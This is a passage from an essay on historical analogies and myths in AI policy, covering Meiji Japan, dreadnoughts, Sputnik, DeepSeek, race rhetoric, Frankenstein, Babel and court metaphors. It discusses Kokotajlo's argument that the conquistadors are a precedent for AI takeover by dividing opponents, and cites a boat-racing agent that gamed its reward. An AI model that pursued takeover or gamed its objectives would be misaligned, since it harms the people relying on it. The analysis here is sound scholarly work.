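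Historians give several reasons for the difference. Until 1864 the Qing government was fighting the Taiping rebellion, in which at least 20 million people died. It collected little tax for the size of its economy. Provincial governors ran most of the arsenals and fleets, so when one fleet fought Japan, the others largely stayed out of the war. Ambitious young men studied classical texts for the civil service examination, which lasted until 1905. Japan's reformers could claim to be restoring an emperor, whereas China's served a dynasty that deep reform might have brought down. The Japanese had also seen what happened to China. The historian Benjamin Elman objects that people judged the Chinese programme a failure only after the defeat of 1895, and a victory at sea would indeed have made the arsenals look like a sensible beginning. Still, China had bought good ships by 1894, and its main weaknesses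 were in the organisations that used them.

### HMS Dreadnought

When HMS *Dreadnought* entered British service in December 1906, it suddenly made every older battleship second-rate. It had ten 12-inch guns, where earlier British battleships usually had four, and its steam turbines made it about three knots faster. This hurt Britain most, because it had far more of the older ships than anyone else. Germany would have needed decades to match the old British fleet, but in the new type of ship it started only a little way behind.

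Admiral Sir John Fisher, who pushed through the design of HMS Dreadnought, argued that other navies would soon build similar ships anyway. American and Japanese designers were already working on battleships armed mainly with heavy guns. If Fisher was right, Britain's old fleet was going to lose its value in any case, and moving first at least gave Britain a head start. People make the same argument about AI when they say that a rival will build whatever they don't build. Fisher's version was easier to check than most because he could point to particular ships that foreign navies had planned.

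Germany widened the Kiel Canal to take larger ships and in 1908 raised its building rate to four large warships a year. In March 1909 Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, warned Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. The government had planned to order four ships that year, but ordered eight after a newspaper campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Germany had nine dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912.

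Britain kept its naval lead up to the war in 1914, at great expense. Talks on limiting the fleets failed in 1912 because Germany wanted a promise of British neutrality in return. The main naval powers did agree to limit battleships at Washington in 1922, decades before nuclear arms control. Battleships suited such a treaty because they are hard to hide. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes the defence analyst Paul Scharre's view that countries restrain themselves only if they can tell whether others are complying, and that checking does not always require inspectors.

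### Sputnik and the missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It weighed 84 kilograms and did little except transmit a radio signal, but a rocket that could put it into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In December the first American attempt to launch a satellite failed when the rocket exploded on the launch pad in front of television cameras.

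The American government made three lasting changes within a year of Sputnik. In February 1958 the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to pay for research that the armed services might neglect. In September President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided student loans and paid for teaching in science, mathematics and foreign languages. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October. Most of this built on earlier efforts. NASA took over the laboratories and roughly 8,000 staff of an aviation research agency founded in 1915. Supporters of federal money for education had been losing votes in Congress for years before Sputnik gave them an opening, much as the elixir deaths did for drug reformers in 1937.

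The United States put a satellite into orbit at the end of January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik, because the army already had a suitable rocket. That should have suggested that the Soviet lead was small. But in 1958 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1962. Photographs from secret U-2 flights gave Eisenhower reason to doubt such figures, but he could not publish them. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the danger of a "missile gap". By September 1961, with pictures from satellites, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and even that was too high. Although the United States was ahead, Kennedy's government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own force later in the decade.

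People often cite Sputnik as proof that a shock from abroad can be good for a country. ARPA, which later paid for the network that grew into the internet, and the education act both support this. However, better science teaching would have been worthwhile even if the Soviet Union had never launched anything. The case for hundreds of extra missiles depended much more on the Soviet Union really being ahead, which nobody had checked.

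### How much did the conquistadors' advantage matter?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who writes about AI, argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that in the early sixteenth century, small Spanish and Portuguese forces with modest advantages in technology and experience conquered far larger societies. He uses these cases to dispute a claim he had heard, that nobody could take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. He says that he is not a historian and that the cases do not prove anything about AI.

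Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519. By Kokotajlo's figures, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers, 16 cannons and 13 boats for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, in May 1521. He also had between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so the Spanish made up roughly 1 per cent of the army. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured the emperor Atahualpa that November.

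The usual reply is that disease and local politics were the main causes of the Spanish conquests. The sequence of events in Mexico supports this. In the summer of 1520, before smallpox reached Tenochtitlan, its people drove Cortés out and killed hundreds of his men. By the time he returned, smallpox had killed many of the city's leaders and soldiers. When the Spanish invaded Peru, an epidemic had probably killed an earlier emperor, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession.

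Kokotajlo responds with his third case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean, including Goa and Malacca, without such help from European diseases. But a critic can fairly answer that taking a port is much easier than taking an empire. Kokotajlo also thinks his conclusion would hold even if Cortés and Pizarro could not have won without disease. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says he has since read more history and has not changed his overall opinion.

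The role of local allies is mixed evidence. The Tlaxcalans, who fought beside Cortés, were old enemies of the Aztecs and saw themselves as using the Spanish. Afterwards the Spanish broke their treaties and ruled over everyone. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that a force need not be stronger than all its opponents together, because it can face them one at a time. It also means that the Spanish depended on divisions among their opponents, and that guns and horses alone would not have been enough.

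The people of Mexico and Peru tried to adapt. In 1536 Manco Inca besieged Cuzco for months, and some of his men learned to fight with captured Spanish weapons and horses, but by then the Spanish held the capital. Perry, by contrast, came to open trade and left Japan's government in place, so the Japanese had fifteen years to argue about their response before the Meiji reforms began.

### Inventing first or spreading widely

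A theory from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding may explain why Japan's schools mattered as well as its ships. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their economies more widely than their rivals do, whoever invented it. Many scholars have instead assumed that a country rises by dominating a "leading sector", a new industry such as chemicals in the late nineteenth century. Ding says that spreading a technology widely requires "skill infrastructure", meaning the schools, training and professional bodies that produce large numbers of competent engineers.

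*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) summarises Ding's evidence from the first two industrial revolutions. In the first, British associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped machinery spread between trades. In the second, Germany had the leading chemists, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine tools and standardised manufacturing across many industries.

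Japan in the 1980s provides the most useful test because the two theories predict different results there. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics and other new industries, so the leading-sector theory implies that Japan should have overtaken the United States. It did not, and Ding argues that this was because American firms outside the electronics industry adopted computers faster and more widely. A simpler explanation is that Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have had to produce about twice as much per person to match the size of the American economy. David Kang, another reviewer, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up but China is.

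Ding told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that his book examines how technology produced Britain's rise, if technology was the main cause, and does not try to explain that rise completely. Daniel Drezner complains that the theory is useful only in retrospect, since nobody can be sure which new technologies will be general-purpose. He adds that if the benefits take decades to arrive, few politicians have a reason to prepare for them. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want Ding to specify in advance which institutions spread a technology well, because otherwise one can always find good institutions in whichever country succeeded. Drezner's first complaint is less of a problem for AI, which most of those involved already consider general-purpose. Wei and Solingen's point is more serious, since a government that wanted to follow Ding's advice would need to know which institutions to build.

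The theory also has a military version. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) studied how armed forces adopted electricity from the 1870s to the Second World War. They found that it affected them through many separate uses, such as searchlights, telephones, radio and gun aiming. Much of the dreadnought's power also depended on electricity, because electrical instruments let one control station direct all the heavy guns together at long range. Eight years after HMS *Dreadnought* appeared, only about half of the British battle fleet could fire its guns that way.

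Contemporaries mostly expected other military uses of electricity, such as the death rays and currents that magazines predicted would blow up ammunition stores from a distance. Even Bradley Fiske, an American officer who invented more than 130 devices and campaigned for electricity in the navy, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but did not make full use of it until about fifteen years later, partly because captains did not want orders from the shore.

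Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces benefit most when they can draw on a strong civilian industry. One of their cases is Russia. Its navy was the first to jam an enemy's radio, in 1904, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent officers to study them in 1877. But Russia had few electrical engineers and imported its most important components. In August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies facing Germany had only 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted unencrypted Russian marching orders and took about 100,000 prisoners at the battle of Tannenberg.

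Ding and Dafoe use submarines to test whether Russia was simply poorer and worse at adopting anything new. Submarines had few civilian uses, so they did not require a broad industrial base. Russia came much closer to Britain in this area, and some of its designs were as good as any abroad. The test is clever but imperfect, because the submarines ran partly on electricity and suffered when the war cut off the supply of German engines. Germany also fits the theory poorly. It had one of the strongest electrical industries in the world, yet the British read its naval codes for much of the war, helped by a German codebook that the Russians had captured and passed on.

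Ding and Dafoe conclude that, with AI, armed forces will benefit more from a large supply of ordinary engineers than from a few star researchers. They also suggest that AI's main military effects may not come until around the 2050s, though they allow that adoption may be getting faster. That estimate is for the combined effect of many uses, and a single use can matter much sooner, as the Russian jamming did.

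### DeepSeek's "Sputnik moment"

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of reasoning. Anyone could download its weights. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the model underlying R1 cost about $5.6 million, far less than observers thought American companies were spending. On 27 January the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call.

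DeepSeek's R1 only partly resembles Sputnik. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched a satellite before the United States had, but OpenAI had shown o1 four months before R1 appeared. DeepSeek had also trained its models on chips that Nvidia designed, and its cost figure left out earlier research and experiments. R1 showed that China was close behind, which makes it more like the Soviet atomic test of 1949. American companies could also study R1 on the day it came out, whereas American engineers could not take apart a Soviet rocket.

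Some policies clearly followed from the alarm. Texas banned DeepSeek from state devices within days, and other American states, Australia and Taiwan imposed similar bans. In April the federal government began to require licences for selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China, but it relented in July. That month the White House published *Winning the Race*, a plan that promised lighter regulation and faster approval for data centres. But not every change that year was a response to DeepSeek. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, on 21 January, before most people had heard of R1, and Trump replaced the Biden administration's AI policy two days later.

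In 1958 Congress passed an education act that put new money into students and teachers. In April 2025 Trump signed an order to promote AI education, but his administration soon proposed cutting by more than half the budget of the National Science Foundation, which supports research and training at universities. If Ding is right about skill infrastructure, the education act was the most valuable part of the response to Sputnik, and it has the weakest counterpart in 2025.

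### Does talk of a race create one?

People who speak of an AI race draw on all of these episodes. The fear of having to live on a rival's terms recalls Japan's treaties of 1858. Vice President JD Vance warned that Americans who paused for safety might "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to an essay in Lawfare. Commentators count models and chips as newspapers once counted dreadnoughts, and treat a single foreign success as a sign that the whole country is behind. The belief that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else resembles Kokotajlo's reading of Cortés.

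Critics say that talk of an AI race helps to create one. If each government believes the other is rushing, each has a reason to rush and to see the other's haste as confirmation. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that both the rhetoric and a real race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Chatham House (2023) listed the claim that AI development is "a race" among the entrenched assumptions governments were basing policy on. Officials have since stated the trade-off between speed and safety openly. Lawfare reports that Pete Hegseth, ordering the armed forces to adopt AI, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

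Some of those who promote the AI race also gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay against safety regulation in which Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". His financial interest does not make him wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence, just as it would have been reasonable in 1909 to ask which newspapers had ties to battleship builders.

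History gives the critics some support. In 1909 and after 1958, governments built ships and missiles in response to estimates of a rival's strength that were far too high. Each rival's advances can also alarm the other. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the best human players of the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee called these victories China's Sputnik moment. In July 2017 the Chinese government announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

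That announcement is also the best evidence for the counterargument that the rivalry exists regardless of what people call it. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies have kept producing strong models. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh accept that the rhetoric partly reflects real changes in strategy. A government that dismissed the competition as talk could repeat the Qing dynasty's mistake of leaving reform to a few provinces.

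Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's later criticism is narrower and easier to defend. He calls the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that the winner could impose its will on everyone else, a "dangerous fiction". Countries can compete for decades without anyone gaining such a lead, as Britain and Germany did in electrical engineering. If Ding is right and the benefits go to the country that uses AI most widely, being a few months ahead in the laboratory matters little and doesn't justify skipping safety tests. If a decisive lead is possible, those months could matter a great deal, but a rival that believed this would also have a reason to attack before the leader finished.

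Both governments could at least check claims about who is ahead before acting on them. This is easier for some AI models than it was for missiles in 1958. Researchers outside China could run DeepSeek's R1 on their own computers and compare it with American models within days, although they could not verify how much DeepSeek had spent. Researchers cannot test a model this way if its developer keeps it private, and governments are most likely to believe the worst about those models.

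## How do myths and metaphors about technology enter policy?

In February 2017 the European Parliament opened a resolution on the law of robotics by mentioning Frankenstein's monster, the golem of Prague and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. It asked the European Commission to consider treating the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" liable for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because they believed science fiction had distorted the Parliament's view of robots. The Commission never proposed giving robots that status.

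Legislators and the public have to make sense of technologies that even specialists understand poorly. *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) argues that they do so by turning to stories they already know. A familiar story suggests whom to blame and what to do. A story like Frankenstein is fiction, so comparisons to it can't be checked against the historical record, but readers can reread the plot and see what people leave out when they retell it.

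### Monsters, genies and saviours

In the Greek poet Hesiod's version of the myth, from about 700 BC, Prometheus steals fire from the gods and gives it to humankind. Zeus has him bound, and an eagle eats his liver, which grows back every night. Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* (1818) "The Modern Prometheus". In the novel, Victor Frankenstein builds a living creature, then recoils and abandons it. The creature is gentle at first but turns violent after everyone it meets rejects it, and it kills Victor's brother, best friend and bride.

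Readers of *Frankenstein* can blame Victor for making the creature or for abandoning it, and the choice affects which rules they will want. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor who held the 1976 hearing on recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to halt the experiments and asked whether they were "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". In 1992 Paul Lewis, an American professor of English, used the word "Frankenfood" for genetically modified crops in a letter to *The New York Times*, and campaigners against the crops took it up. Someone who blames Victor for abandoning the creature would instead let makers go ahead but hold them liable for what follows. "Electronic persons" fit neither reading, because they would have moved liability from the maker to the machine. Shelley's plot is also a poor guide to dividing responsibility for AI, because Victor works alone and in secret, whereas an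 AI system passes from a developer to a customer to a user, and any of them may be at fault.

Hesiod's gods punish both Prometheus and humankind. They send Pandora, who opens a jar (a sixteenth-century mistranslation made it a box) and lets out every evil, leaving only hope inside. The genie comes from the *Thousand and One Nights*, in which a fisherman unseals a jar and releases a jinni who threatens to kill him. People now use both stories to mean that a release cannot be undone. Warren Buffett told Berkshire Hathaway's shareholders in May 2024 that the makers of nuclear weapons had let a genie out of the bottle, and that AI was already partway out.

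People who hear that the genie is out of the bottle may conclude that governments must act before a technology is released, or that it is already too late to act. In the story, though, the fisherman gets the jinni back into the jar. He says he doesn't believe anyone so large could fit inside, and when the jinni climbs in to prove it, he closes the lid. Governments have sometimes regained control of a technology too. After signing an agreement at Montreal in 1987, they ended nearly all production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although American controls on encryption mostly failed. The proverb is about right for an AI model with published weights, but wrong for one that a company can still switch off.

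The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, warned in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964) that machines, like magic, may give people what they ask for instead of what they should have asked for. He discussed the legend of the golem, a man made of clay, and Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" (1797). In the best-known golem legend, Rabbi Judah Loew brings one to life in sixteenth-century Prague to protect the city's Jews, and it runs wild when he forgets to deactivate it before the Sabbath. In other versions, a golem ordered to fetch water floods the house. Goethe's plot is nearly the same. The apprentice enchants a broom to carry water, forgets the word that stops it, and ends up with two brooms when he splits it with an axe.

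Researchers have since seen this happen. In 2016 OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat-racing game. The program scored more points by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, so it never finished the race. People with the golem in mind tend to favour careful testing, limits on what a system may do unsupervised, and a reliable way to stop it. These precautions are sensible, but the stories make them look more sufficient than they are. In Goethe's poem the sorcerer comes home and says the right word, but AI developers have no more capable expert to rescue them. The apprentice also means no harm, so the poem offers little help with a system that does exactly what a criminal tells it to.

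The hopeful story is a version of the Christian one, in which humankind falls and is saved. Francis Bacon, an early champion of experimental science, wrote in 1620 that people had lost their innocence and their command of nature at the Fall. He thought religion could partly restore the innocence, while the arts and sciences restored the command. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity too cheap to meter. In *National Varieties of Artificial Intelligence Discourses* (2020), Ossewaarde and Gulenc report a similar faith in West European AI policy, with governments mythologising AI as "a benevolent, heroic force" and presenting it as the answer to national problems.

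A government that expects a technology to solve society's problems will subsidise it and hurry its adoption. It may overlook problems that are not technical. For example, software can reorder a hospital's waiting list, but it won't shorten a list that is long because the hospital cannot pay enough nurses.

### Babel or Jerusalem

Tech Policy Press' *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw* retells the nine-verse story of Babel. Everyone on earth speaks one language. The people settle on a plain, bake bricks, and start to build a city and a tower that will reach the heavens, hoping to make a name for themselves and to stay together. God confuses their speech so that they can no longer understand one another, and they stop building and scatter.

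On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a letter setting out Church teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) begins by saying that humanity must choose "either to construct a new Tower of Babel" or to build a city where God and people live together. The model for the second city is Jerusalem, which the Babylonians had destroyed, taking many of its people into exile. Nehemiah, an official of the Persian king, returned there in the fifth century BC and organised the rebuilding of its walls. According to the Order of the Holy Sepulchre, Leo stresses that Nehemiah "did not impose solutions from above" but gave each family a section of wall and listened to its concerns. Leo uses "Babel syndrome" to mean worshipping profit at the expense of the weak and pretending that data can capture everything about a person.

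Leo chose his other images just as carefully. WNYC's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity* reports that when he presented the encyclical, he said AI "needs to be disarmed" and explained that he wanted a word strong enough to attract attention. Yet he has also called AI a possible "construction site of history" and told people not to fear it. The first image implies that AI should be kept out of most people's hands, while the second implies that everyone should join in, as they did on Nehemiah's building site. The two are compatible if the first refers to AI in warfare and the second to AI in schools and clinics, but someone who hears only the first will get a very different idea of what the Pope wants from someone who hears only the second.

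The encyclical also rests on a historical analogy. Leo signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum* ("Of New Things"), Leo XIII's letter on capital and labour, according to OSV News' *Magnifica Humanitas*. Soon after his election in 2025, the Pope told the cardinals that he had taken the name Leo mainly because of that letter. In 1891 Leo XIII rejected the socialists' plan to abolish private property. But he also wrote that workers had a right to form associations, that a wage should be enough for a thrifty worker to live on, and that the state had a special duty to protect the poor.

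Unlike the Babel comparison, this one can be checked against the historical record. *Rerum Novarum* encouraged Catholic trade unions and political parties in several countries, and its language may have reached the courts. In 1907 an Australian judge, H. B. Higgins, had to set a "fair and reasonable" wage at a factory that made harvesting machines. He settled on seven shillings a day, which he thought would keep an unskilled labourer and his family in "frugal comfort", a phrase some historians trace to the encyclical. His standard influenced Australian wage decisions for decades.

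The cases differ in two important ways. First, Leo XIII wrote after most of a century of factory work, so he could describe conditions that inspectors and parliamentary committees had already documented. Leo XIV wrote less than four years after chatbots came into wide use, and his warnings about mass unemployment are still forecasts. Second, workers' associations, the remedy Leo XIII proposed in 1891, get much of their strength from the threat to stop work, and AI could weaken that threat.

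Leo wants active politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", and says that calling for slower adoption does not mean opposing progress. He wants the state to take responsibility for preventing mass unemployment, and to regulate data as a shared good instead of leaving it entirely in private hands. He also asks for public rules that make it clearer how online platforms select what people see, and for "rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in war. He rejects the common view that technology is neutral and only its use can be good or bad. His position implies that regulators should examine how developers design a system as well as how customers use it. As OSV News summarises them, most of these demands are aims, and legislators would still have to decide details such as who may use the shared data.

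*What 'Magnifica Humanitas' misunderstood about The Tower of Babel, Nehemiah and A.I* (Chopra-McGowan, 2026), an article by a Hebrew Bible scholar in the Jesuit review America Magazine, disputes the contrast between Babel and Nehemiah's Jerusalem. Chopra-McGowan points out that God says nothing will be impossible for the builders with one language, so the danger is their actual power rather than a delusion of it. On her reading, the story warns against concentrating power in a single system, because people who all depend on the same channels are easy to watch and control. Nehemiah manages an empire's resources, enforces compliance and builds walls that keep people out. In chapter 13, he boasts of beating men who had married foreign women and pulling out their hair.

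On her reading of Babel, the builders' fault was concentrated power rather than pride, so the remedy would have to go beyond better motives. Governments should make sure that no one company or state controls the technology. Leo partly agrees with her, since he warns against a single digital language and says that a "more moral AI" is no solution if only a few people decide what is moral. *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, an early medieval Jewish retelling, supports his emphasis on the weak. In it, the builders weep when a brick falls from the tower but take no notice when a man does. Neither reading makes God's remedy easy to copy, because he stops people from understanding one another, while Leo wants more diplomacy.

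The criticism of Nehemiah is harder to answer, though Leo draws on chapters 2 to 6, which suit his purpose better than chapter 13 would. In chapter 5 Nehemiah makes the rich return fields they had taken from indebted neighbours. But the same chapters show that a foreign king gave him his authority and supplied the timber. Chopra-McGowan doesn't think this invalidates Leo's concerns about AI, and a legislator could accept Leo's demands on jobs and data without relying on either story. The objection matters more for anyone who takes Nehemiah as a model of how to govern, because his methods are then part of the lesson.

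### From a comparison to a court ruling

Most comparisons that influence policy are less dramatic than Babel. Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI collects 55 and sorts them into five groups.

| Group | What the comparisons describe | Example | What it draws officials' attention to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | A black box | Secrecy and lack of accountability |
| Operation | How it works | A parrot that repeats patterns | Bias and the absence of real understanding |
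| Relation | How people stand towards it | An animal | Owners' liability, and protection from abuse |
| Function | What people use it for | A judge | Fair procedure and the rule of law |
| Impact | Its side effects | A pollutant | Energy use, or the quality of information online |

Maas describes five stages at which such comparisons can have an effect, starting in the laboratory. In the early 1950s Soviet ideologists attacked cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. Soviet researchers therefore treated computers as tools for thinking and did not try to build machines that thought. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "artificial intelligence" until 1987. By then the US government was four years into a billion-dollar programme to build "machines that think".

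Comparisons also affect who studies a technology. Lawyers took more interest in software once scholars compared computer code to legal texts. At the third stage, comparisons help decide which problems reach the political agenda. Campaigners helped get blinding lasers and landmines banned by emphasizing the injuries these weapons caused, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots". When officials start drafting policy, a comparison can suggest which existing rules to use. If they think of AI as a product, they will turn to product-safety law, which is poorly suited to risks that arise while a developer is still building the system. Finally, legislators and judges use comparisons to write and interpret the law.

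Comparisons accompanied the decisions in Maas's cases, but it is often hard to tell how much they influenced them. Maas writes that the US military's habit of calling the internet a "space", a domain of war like land or sea, supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But the Pentagon set up that command soon after a 2008 breach of its classified networks, and it would probably have reorganised even if it had called the internet something else.

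The effect is clearer in court, where a judge has to give reasons. In the 2000s Americans began to sue search engines over what they left out. Christopher Langdon, for example, sued to make Google carry his advertisements and rank his political websites prominently. In 2007 a federal court in Delaware dismissed his claims, relying on a 1974 Supreme Court decision that Florida could not force a newspaper to print a candidate's reply to criticism. People who agree about how Google works can still reach opposite results, depending on what they compare it to. If a search engine is like a newspaper, its rankings are editorial opinions protected by the First Amendment, but if it is like a telephone company, which has to connect everyone's calls, the government may be able to require equal treatment.

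In March 2014 a judge in New York used the same comparison, between search results and a newspaper editor's choices, to dismiss a suit by democracy activists who complained that the Chinese search engine Baidu was hiding their writings from American users. He quoted an article that made the comparison and had begun as a paper commissioned by Google. Two months later the European Court of Justice instead classed Google as a "controller" of personal data and ordered it to remove some links when the people concerned asked. The newspaper comparison leaves out important differences. An editor reads the stories, and readers know that a newspaper has opinions, whereas many people take a search ranking as a neutral measure of relevance.

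Courts are now deciding what to compare AI to. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post, so a chatbot's owner would like judges to see the chatbot as a kind of search engine that finds other people's words. If judges decide that it writes its own, the owner may be liable for its false statements. In copyright cases, artists have called image generators "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Defenders compare the software to an inspector who measures paintings and keeps only the measurements. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco, William Alsup, likened training a model on books to teaching schoolchildren to write. Two days later another judge on the same court, Vince Chhabria, called the comparison inapt, because no child can produce endless competing books with almost no effort. Both judges still found that the training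 before them was fair use, so the comparison did not decide the result. It may decide later cases, because an author who follows Chhabria's reasoning will bring evidence of lost sales.

Vivid metaphors have usually disappeared by the time a law is published. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of recent research, reports that scholars found mostly bland metaphors in the European Union's AI Act, such as journey and tool. Even bland metaphors can affect who is blamed when something goes wrong. A radiology study in the survey argues that calling software an "assistant" or "ally" lets responsibility shift away from the doctor, while calling it a "tool" keeps responsibility with the doctor. The survey also quotes the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who responds to popular demands for "guardrails" along AI's dangerous path by asking whether people should take a different path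 instead.

### The stories in national strategies

Since 2016 many governments have published AI strategies. Because a strategy can contain both a story about the future and a budget, it is a good place to see how one affects the other. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Bareis and Katzenbach compared the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany and found much the same story in all four: AI is coming whatever anyone does, it will change everything, and the nation's leaders must therefore step in to secure its benefits.

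National AI strategies promise very different futures. France called its strategy "AI for humanity". According to Futures Garden's *Comparison of national AI strategies*, a summary of the study, the American strategy did not discuss ethics, and China's described its goals as future achievements and treated AI as an answer to nearly every national problem.

Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments help bring about the future they describe by then putting large sums behind these promises, creating a "lock-in". This is plausible, since money for laboratories and data centres creates jobs and companies that later governments will be reluctant to abandon. But lock-in is not automatic. The American programme to build thinking machines ended in 1993 without producing any, and by then the government had moved on to other priorities.

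A strategy is also a poor guide to what a whole country believes. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany for *Negotiating AI(s) futures* (2025), and found competing visions in each country. This is somewhat encouraging for diplomats, because *How National Narratives Drive AI Policy* (2026) attributes much of the failure to coordinate AI rules to conflicting national stories. It encourages policymakers to learn one another's stories, but suggests that narrow technical subjects, where governments have the same needs, are a more practical place to start. The AI-incident channel between Washington and Beijing is an example.

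Earlier technologies prompted the same promises. *The Digital Sublime* (2004), by the communications scholar Vincent Mosco, compares enthusiasts' claims about the internet in the 1990s with earlier claims about the telegraph, electricity and radio. Enthusiasts repeatedly expected the latest invention to abolish distance and transform politics. Mosco thinks a technology has its greatest effects once people no longer find it wonderful, as happened with electricity in American factories.

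In *Imagining the thinking machine* (2020), Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore use articles from *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* to trace how the myth of a thinking machine grew between the 1950s and the early 1970s. They identify three habits. Writers borrowed terms from other fields, such as psychology, to describe what computers did. They assumed that future work would soon remove present shortcomings. They also argued constantly about whether machines could think, and because this kept the idea in front of readers, sceptics helped to spread it. The study explains why people believed in thinking machines long before anyone could build a convincing one, but it does not show that the believers were wrong. Many of the abilities promised then have since arrived, though decades late.

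### Do myths serve the people who tell them?

Mosco's more serious charge is that myths remove a subject from political debate. If people believe a technology is bound to transform the world, nobody has to justify it, and objections from those who would lose by it seem pointless. *Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) makes a similar complaint about influential technology commentators, arguing that they draw false equivalences between human and artificial intelligence. Companies gain from this kind of talk because investors will pay more for shares in a business if they believe its machines will soon think. Even a frightening story like Frankenstein can help, since a firm that warns its product may be dangerous is also telling customers how powerful it is.

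The charge of self-interest applies to other storytellers too. A finance minister who promises that AI will rescue public services can put off raising taxes to pay for them. A pope has an interest in a story about the failure of a city built without God. Having an interest shouldn't disqualify a storyteller, because almost all of them have one.

Defenders of myths reply that myths let people discuss what a technology is for. Experts usually debate means, such as which tests to run or how to contain a bacterium, and citizens without their training have little to add. But anyone can have an opinion on whether Victor Frankenstein should have made his creature. Vellucci's crude comparison to the novel raised the question of what genetic engineering was for, which the biologists at Asilomar had set aside. Paltieli says in *The political imaginary of National AI Strategies* that even official documents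 have a similar use, because they help citizens picture what a democracy with AI might look like.

Both sides describe something real, and which of them is right about a particular story depends largely on whether the story leaves listeners anything to decide. The story of Babel does, since Chopra-McGowan could use the text of Genesis to answer the Pope, and their disagreement about pride and power is a disagreement about what governments should do. The claim that AI will arrive whatever anyone chooses leaves open only who will get there first. The word "race" has the same effect. *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021), a briefing for the European Parliament, criticized such language for stressing competition at the expense of cooperation.

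The defence is weaker when only a few people can make their stories heard. Popes, presidents and the heads of large companies can put a new image in front of millions of people in a day, while a nurses' union or a town council usually has to respond to the images they choose. One result is a lack of visions of AI as a public good, which Katzenbach said he missed in the strategies he was studying, in HIIG's interview *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI* (2019).

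## Do analogies and metaphors change what people decide?

Comparisons can change what people decide, but most of the effects psychologists have measured are small, and one well-known result shrank when researchers repeated the experiment. It is much easier to show that people use a comparison than that it changes their decisions. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, for example, records a shift from images such as the crystal ball and the oracle in 2024 to the funhouse mirror and snake oil a year later. Such a record cannot show whether someone who read "snake oil" came to trust AI less, or already distrusted it and liked the phrase. To find out, researchers have to give similar people different comparisons and see whether their decisions differ.

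### Invented crises and real ones

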